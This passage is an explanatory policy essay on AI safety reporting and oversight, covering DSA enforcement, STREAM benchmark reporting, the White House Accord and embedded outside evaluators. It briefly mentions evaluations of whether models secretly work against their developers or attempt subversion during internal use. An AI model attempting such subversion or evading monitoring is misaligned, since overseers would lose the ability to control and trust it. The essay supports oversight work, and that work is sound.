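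This test cannot be applied under the DSA, which requires companies to report accuracy but does not define it or require a target set in advance. The template makes companies explain their method, but it does not fill either gap. A company may define accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse, as TikTok once did. The platform in the example would then report 95.3%. Appeal results could not serve as a check on that figure because it is calculated from them, and the company could raise it by rejecting more appeals.

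Agarwal and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a target, the date they set it, the exact set of decisions it covers, and the source of every accuracy figure. They work at Meta, which would have to comply with such a rule. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that companies might respond by choosing targets they are sure to meet.

AI safety frameworks are ahead of the DSA in one respect, because some set numerical limits in advance. xAI's did so until the company removed its limit on lying.

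### Audits and fines

For two years in a row, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, has rated it non-compliant on protecting children. Pornhub refuses to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument, but auditors can't force the companies that pay them to change, and Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub refused again in its latest assessment.

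Auditors' reports can also be vague. The Knight Georgetown Institute criticised both the assessments and the first audits for lacking specificity, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) finds the DSA's auditing framework ambiguous in several respects.

The Commission first fined a company for a poor risk assessment in May 2026, when it ordered the Chinese marketplace Temu to pay €200 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The assessment was therefore boilerplate in the strict sense, and it also seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. When an independent organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers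 failed basic safety tests.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir (2026) that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems (*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to judge its safeguards.

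In most of the other cases, the complaints cover both the report and the company's conduct. In a preliminary finding on children under 13, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", according to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. The largest fine up to July 2026 was €550 million, imposed on AliExpress for failing to stop sales of illegal products (Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*).

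On 3 December the Commission issued another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, which "remained largely unchanged" over its first four yearly reports. Meta can still contest the finding. But the case shows how a regulator can use repetitive reports, because a company that describes the same danger four years in a row can hardly argue that it didn't know about it.

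### What is different for AI models

ECNL, Liberties and other groups could criticise the platforms' assessments because the DSA eventually makes companies publish them, along with an audit. Under the EU code, only the AI Office gets the full Model Report, and companies have to publish a summary only under certain conditions. People outside the AI Office can therefore read what X wrote about AI-generated sexual images but aren't entitled to read a Model Report on Grok.

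Three rounds of similar complaints show that publication alone has not made the platforms' reports good. But publication lets outsiders point out weak reports to the regulator, which gives companies some reason to take more care. The AI Office will have to find weak Model Reports without that help from outsiders.

The code improves on the DSA by requiring much more specific evidence, so a report as general as Temu's would clearly not comply. Model Reports are also due around launch instead of once a year.

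Enforcement may still be too slow for AI models. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and fined it 19 months later. Temu was still selling chargers by then, but an AI developer could have replaced the model in question several times. The AI Office would also need its own evidence to prove that a Model Report underestimated a danger, and testing whether a model helps people build weapons is much harder than buying a charger and testing its safety.

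## Proposed report formats and outside checks

The DSA's common templates required platforms to report accuracy but did not define it, so companies could report different measures under the same heading. Researchers have proposed formats for AI reports that would show much more about how a company arrived at each number. Other proposals concern who checks the numbers, because a company could follow a format and still leave out a test it ran.

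### A checklist for biology and chemistry tests

STREAM is a standard for reporting on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts, some from AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. For example, it gets half a point for printing one sample question with an answer, even if the dangerous parts are blacked out, and the full point if it also states whether the question is typical of the test.

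McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with empty text. They preferred narrow questions, such as whether a report gives the question-writers' experience in the field, to vague ones, such as whether it describes how the test was developed. They also count only information in the report itself. Google's robotics card, which referred readers to another model's card for its limitations, would lose points under a similar rule.

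In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. One of the tests they examined was the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures. The table compares STREAM's criteria with what OpenAI published about o3's result on this test.

| Part of STREAM | What a report should include | OpenAI's o3 card |
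|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The misuse scenario, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, a sample question | No sample question |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions, who or what graded the answers, how well graders agreed | Gave the format (choose one answer) but not how it affected difficulty |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version, safeguards in use, how testers brought out the model's full ability | No full account of the testers' methods |
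| Performance (3) | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | 59%, with no labelled margin of error |
| Baseline (5) | Human scores and who the humans were, or another comparison | Gave human scores |
| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions, what would prove them wrong, forecasts, time allowed for review, disagreements | Did not specify what would prove its conclusions wrong |

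The question format affected whether the test showed progress. o3 and OpenAI's older model o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have seen no improvement. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have known about this later recommendation, but a sentence about the easier format would have warned readers that the test might no longer distinguish between strong models.

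Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, gave a margin of error for the virology test but no human scores, and compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores for all six tests in the report, Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

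For 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary, at least one of the three reports gave at least some of the information, but none met the other seven. The companies could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another's best practices. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, which might make them strict or lenient, but they sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

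STREAM has two large gaps. It assesses only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a useless test. It also excludes trials with human volunteers, such as Harrow's virus-growing test, and attempts to break a model's safeguards, which produced some of the most useful findings in OpenAI's 2026 cards. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be relatively easy to extend to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

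### An earlier proposal for regular reports

STREAM concerns one kind of test, but *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) was meant to cover a developer's disclosure much more broadly. It proposed that developers publish structured reports at regular intervals, as social media companies already did on content moderation. The proposal addressed the problem of companies choosing their own headings and included sample entries drawn from public information about several models.

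A few months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), in which the average score rose to 58, published a report on each participating company after the company had checked it. The researchers called these "rudimentary forms" of the reports they had in mind. But regular reports would suit fast-changing models less well than reports with release-based deadlines, as in SB 53 and the EU code.

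### How a fixed format can go out of date

A regulator could standardise the facts a company reports about a test, the test itself, or the score that counts as dangerous. Any of these would make reports easier to compare, but prescribing tests and scores is riskier while the science is still new. A test can stop showing progress, as the easier virology test did, and developers might stop inventing better tests if only the official one counted.

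STREAM mostly standardises which facts reports include. Medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent, similarly list what researchers should report about a clinical trial without specifying which drug to test.

Even a list of facts to report can become dated. The number of questions is useful to know for a multiple-choice exam, but much less useful for a test in which a model works alone for days on one problem. McCaslin and colleagues therefore call their standard "version 1" and expect to revise it.

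A fixed core with free text would solve part of this problem. Suppose a regulator asks every developer to fill in the same few fields about a common hacking test and then add anything a reader should know. Harrow's entry for Alder might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Common hacking test, version 2, 200 tasks |
| Set-up | Instructions to plan and check; a computer for running code |
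| Attempts per task | One |
| Safeguards during the test | Off |
| Result | 90 tasks (45%) |
| 95% margin of error | 38% to 52% |
| Harrow's threshold for extra safeguards | 40% |
| Notes | Six tasks failed because our test computer crashed, and we counted them as failures. One of our two reviewers thinks the threshold is too high. |

If every company published these fields as a machine-readable file, software could put Alder's result next to the result for Birch, Pike's model. The margin of error would stop readers from making too much of the difference. For a score p on n tasks, a common approximation is

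p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones. Birch scored 38% with the same tools, so its range is 31% to 45%. The two ranges overlap, and both include 40%, although only Alder's score is above that threshold.

The notes contain information that the form's designers would not have anticipated, such as the crashes that interrupted six of Alder's tasks. If Alder had solved all six, its score would have been 48%. A later version of the form could add a field for crashes. A regulator that wanted to replace the test could have companies run the old and new versions once on the same model, so that readers could relate the old scores to the new ones.

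Standards bodies could eventually supply the core of a common report format. Once harmonised European standards exist for their models, providers will be able to use them to show compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate reveals little about any particular model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a taxonomy of biological tests in 2024. Shared names for tests are useful, but two companies can use the same name and still choose different tools, thresholds and numbers of attempts.

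### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

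The Accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

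Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. As Mascellino describes the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the layers includes publishing them. The Accord may help companies find their own mistakes, but by itself it won't give the public reports to compare.

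The Accord also doesn't specify who may carry out an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might check controls it helped design, or agree to examine so little that customers mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is right. DSA audits have had similar problems even though they are required by law.

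### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have gone further than hiring an auditor and are letting outside researchers work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. METR can see that information and publish its conclusions. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether this arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

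OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners had already proposed minimum terms for this kind of work in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as senior staff doing comparable work, and not to be paid based on their findings. Under these terms, companies could redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security and privacy.

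Apollo's terms with OpenAI meet some of these conditions. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect the conclusions.

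Independence depends on more than access. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Other critics worry more about shared beliefs than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about the dangers of AI. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, would help with both problems.

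### What an audit against a thin framework can show

Suppose Harrow promises to run the common hacking test on every model, giving each one a computer to use, and to add safeguards if the score reaches 40%. Pike promises only "appropriate" tests and safeguards. Harrow's auditor reports a violation because the company tested one small model without a computer. Pike's auditor reports no violation because staff ran some tests and considered them appropriate. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would wrongly trust Pike more than Harrow.

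Pike's audit could still be useful, because the auditor can check the published scores against the records even if Pike promised little. But the auditor can't use Pike's framework to judge whether the tests were good enough. The Illinois audits have the same limit.

An evaluator can avoid this limit by examining a claim about the model itself. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could find this claim false even if OpenAI's framework didn't mention subversion.

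Such investigations are harder to compare than audits because each evaluator asks its own questions. METR offers the best chance of comparison because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its first assessment at OpenAI will cover only one large training run. The methods are also immature. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

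### A body that writes the standards

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit overseen by the SEC, writes the accounting standards so that companies don't write their own. Gallagher suggests this as a model for AI and notes that nobody thinks a listed company should write the accounting rules its auditors apply.

An equivalent body for AI could define the risk tiers and choose the common tests. "High" would then mean the same thing in every system card, and an auditor could fail a company whose own framework was too weak. Gallagher also describes a version proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods.

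Competition between licensed bodies might produce better methods, but companies could choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences. A single standard-setter avoids that danger but might be slow, and would probably have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it sets standards for. New accounting standards did much to lengthen annual reports, and standards for AI safety reports could have the same effect.

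No such body exists for AI yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but this would leave the companies in charge of setting them.

### Public replies and whistleblowers

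Without waiting for a standard-setter, a regulator could improve reports by publishing its replies to weak ones, as the SEC does with its comment letters. If Harrow reported only "45% on a hacking test", the regulator might ask how many attempts the model had and whether it could run code. Pike could read those questions and answer them in its own next report. A public question about a particular flaw in a safeguard could help an attacker, so the regulator would have to keep some questions private.

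Whistleblowers can reveal things that a format or a letter can't, such as a test that a company concealed. But they risk their careers, so they are unlikely to come forward about a merely vague report. Outside evaluators also need protection, especially in California, where lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even when an evaluator's findings embarrass the company.

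### Whether legal review makes reports less candid

Most of these proposals would give a company's lawyers more to worry about. The most useful sentence for an expert in Harrow's notes is probably "One of our two reviewers thinks the threshold is too high." A lawyer might worry that the state's Attorney General would quote it in court after an accident, and suggest "Our reviewers discussed the threshold" instead, which is true but nearly worthless. On this view, candour depends on trust between researchers, and a company that once volunteered its doubts will stop when others can use them against it.

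OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex somewhat supports the argument, because critics based their accusation on the company's own note about its ambiguous wording. Apollo's terms also show how carefully OpenAI controls informal statements. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, even though offhand remarks may be the most candid evidence Apollo hears.

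There is little direct evidence about what lawyers remove, because their advice to companies is normally confidential. In the best-known testimony from a developer's staff, Holden Karnofsky remarked on the pressure to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities, but he was discussing a voluntary promise, not a legal duty.

The voluntary reports were also less candid than the argument assumes. None of the three that Reed and colleagues examined specified what would prove its conclusions wrong. SB 53 had not yet passed and the EU code had not yet come out, so neither can have caused that omission. And if Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI's evaluators, a voluntary promise of access shrank within about two months.

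Legislators can reduce the danger without giving up mandatory reports. SB 53 already protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and legislators could extend that protection to companies that admit they may have misread their own framework. STREAM lets a developer withhold a hazardous detail if an independent party receives the detail and vouches for it in the report. Outside evaluators can also publish doubts that a company's lawyers would have deleted.

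Apollo's reports could provide some of the missing evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers still wouldn't learn what the employees had said, but they could see how often OpenAI refused to confirm their statements.
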